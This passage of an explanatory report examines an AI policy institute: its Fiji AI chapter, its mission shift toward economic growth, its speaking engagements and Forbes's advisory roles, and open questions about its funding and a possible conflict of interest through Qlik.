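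Fiji's national budget also has no dedicated line for AI research. This weakens the claim that Fiji now leads its own digital policy, because the World Bank and the ADB still pay for much of the work. The authors warn that Fiji's plans could stall without steady funding.

They recommend that Fiji finish its AI ethics framework, invest in computing, do more to train and keep skilled people, and find money for research. They also want Pacific states to pool resources and expertise. They do not mention the Technical Assistance Facility, which two of them had proposed for this purpose less than two years earlier.

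The chapter says that Fiji has a Data Protection Act but gives no year or source. According to Fiji Global News, the 2024 report found no specific law on personal data, only a constitutional right to privacy and rules for particular sectors such as banking and medicine. Parliament could have passed an act in between, but the earlier account is more detailed and is probably safer to rely on until someone finds the statute.

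### A new mission, and Brimble's part in it

By 2024 the institute had also rewritten its mission, which a year earlier had been about the risks of AI. Brimble's slides described the institute as a "global nonprofit organization" committed to strengthening Asia-Pacific economies by "facilitating the responsible development and adoption" of AI. The aim was now economic growth, and the word "responsible" was the main remaining reference to harm.

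The new wording has lasted, with small variations. Forbes's profile for The AI Summit Singapore in May 2026 refers to Asia-Pacific economies, while Tech Policy Press, an online magazine that lists Forbes as a contributor, uses only "economies". The older emphasis remains in some places, such as the AI Speakers Agency's profile, which still credits Forbes with raising awareness of the risks that AI poses to society.

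Brimble probably had some influence on the change. He joined in 2023 after decades of work on industrial development, foreign investment and similar subjects, and his Tech Policy Press profile mentions small businesses, fragile states and fair growth. The new mission fits his career better than it fits the ethics interviews of the first podcast season, but the institute has not attributed the change to him.

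The institute continued to support regulation after the change. In the same slides, Brimble called for "comprehensive regulations" on ethics, data privacy and accountability, as well as independent oversight bodies and enforced audits of AI in health care, finance and education. These proposals were firmer than most of the 2023 report, which left more room for self-regulation.

### Joint work, speeches and personal appointments

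Forbes's biographies credit the institute with collaborations with international organisations, governments and industry, but seldom name the partners. The clearest examples of joint work are its contribution to the ASEAN workshop on generative AI, which left officials with reading material, and the Fiji chapter, a published study.

The link with the Asian Development Bank (ADB) is looser and does not amount to a joint programme. Forbes and Brimble both spoke on 24 September 2024 at a three-day ADB event in Manila. *Digital x ADB 2024* (2024) describes the event as a way for the bank's staff, consultants and partners to learn about digital technology. Forbes (2024) presented *The Responsible Use and Development of AI in Asean* in a session on infrastructure and skills, and Brimble spoke later that day on ethics and governance. Brimble's earlier work for the bank may have helped with the invitation.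 Speakers from OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also spoke at the event, and the bank states that the views on its site are not necessarily its own.

Forbes's appearances in Singapore, including those at the AI Summit, Singapore Technology Week and the trade show eCommerce Expo Asia, are also speaking engagements. She can present the institute's views to companies there, but the organisers choose speakers to attract an audience and do not usually take a position on what the speakers say.

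Forbes personally holds two further roles. In one, she sits on a Dubai International Financial Centre advisory committee on personal data in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, according to the Asian Development Bank. The centre, a business zone with its own laws and courts, has had binding rules on this subject since 2023, so the role brings her closer to binding law than most of the institute's work in the Asia-Pacific does.

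The other is with Qlik, which sells software for managing and analysing data. TahawulTech's *Qlik appoints AWS director to the board of their AI Council* reported that Qlik set up the council in 2024 to bring outside expertise into its products and its advice to customers. The other members are Rumman Chowdhury, Nina Schick, Michael Bronstein and Mark Relph, who joined from Amazon Web Services. Relph wrote in *Joining Qlik’s AI Council* that the members' expertise ranges from AI research to policy and international cooperation.

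At a Qlik conference in 2025, Forbes argued that how people respond to AI matters more than what it does to them. In SiliconANGLE's *Qlik AI Council sets the bar for ethical, human-centered AI* (2025), she said the people who did best that year would be those "learning alongside technology". Her argument fits the institute's work on digital literacy, but it leaves out people who have little control over whether an employer or a ministry uses AI on them. She also praised Qlik for bringing together people from different disciplines. SiliconANGLE disclosed that it was a paid media partner for the conference and said that sponsors had no editorial control.

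### Funding and independence

The institute calls itself an "independent catalyst", but little is known about who funds it. Brimble's slides list no funders, and the only visible sign of income is the Audible messages on the early podcast. It is also unclear who paid for the Pacific Islands research. A donor list or annual accounts would resolve most of these questions.

Forbes's work for Qlik raises a possible conflict of interest. The institute advises governments on rules and encourages them to adopt AI, while its president advises a company that sells AI products. Qlik wants organisations to build AI on "clean, trusted and governed data", and it sells software for that purpose. It could therefore gain from two of the institute's recommendations, faster AI adoption and regulations that require companies to keep their data in better order.

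There is no evidence that Qlik has influenced the institute's research. Its products do not appear in the three Pacific case studies or the Fiji chapter, and the institute was urging governments to regulate AI before the council existed. Forbes has been open about the role, which appears in most of her recent biographies, though the Fiji chapter gives only her title at the institute. Neither Qlik nor Forbes seems to have said publicly whether the position is paid, or whether any payment goes to the institute.

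The institute does not appear to have responded to these questions or published a policy on conflicts of interest. It did answer Watson's criticism of its advice on AI strategies in some detail, so it is willing to defend its work in public. If each report briefly stated the institute's funding and its officers' outside roles, Pacific officials could judge the advice for themselves.
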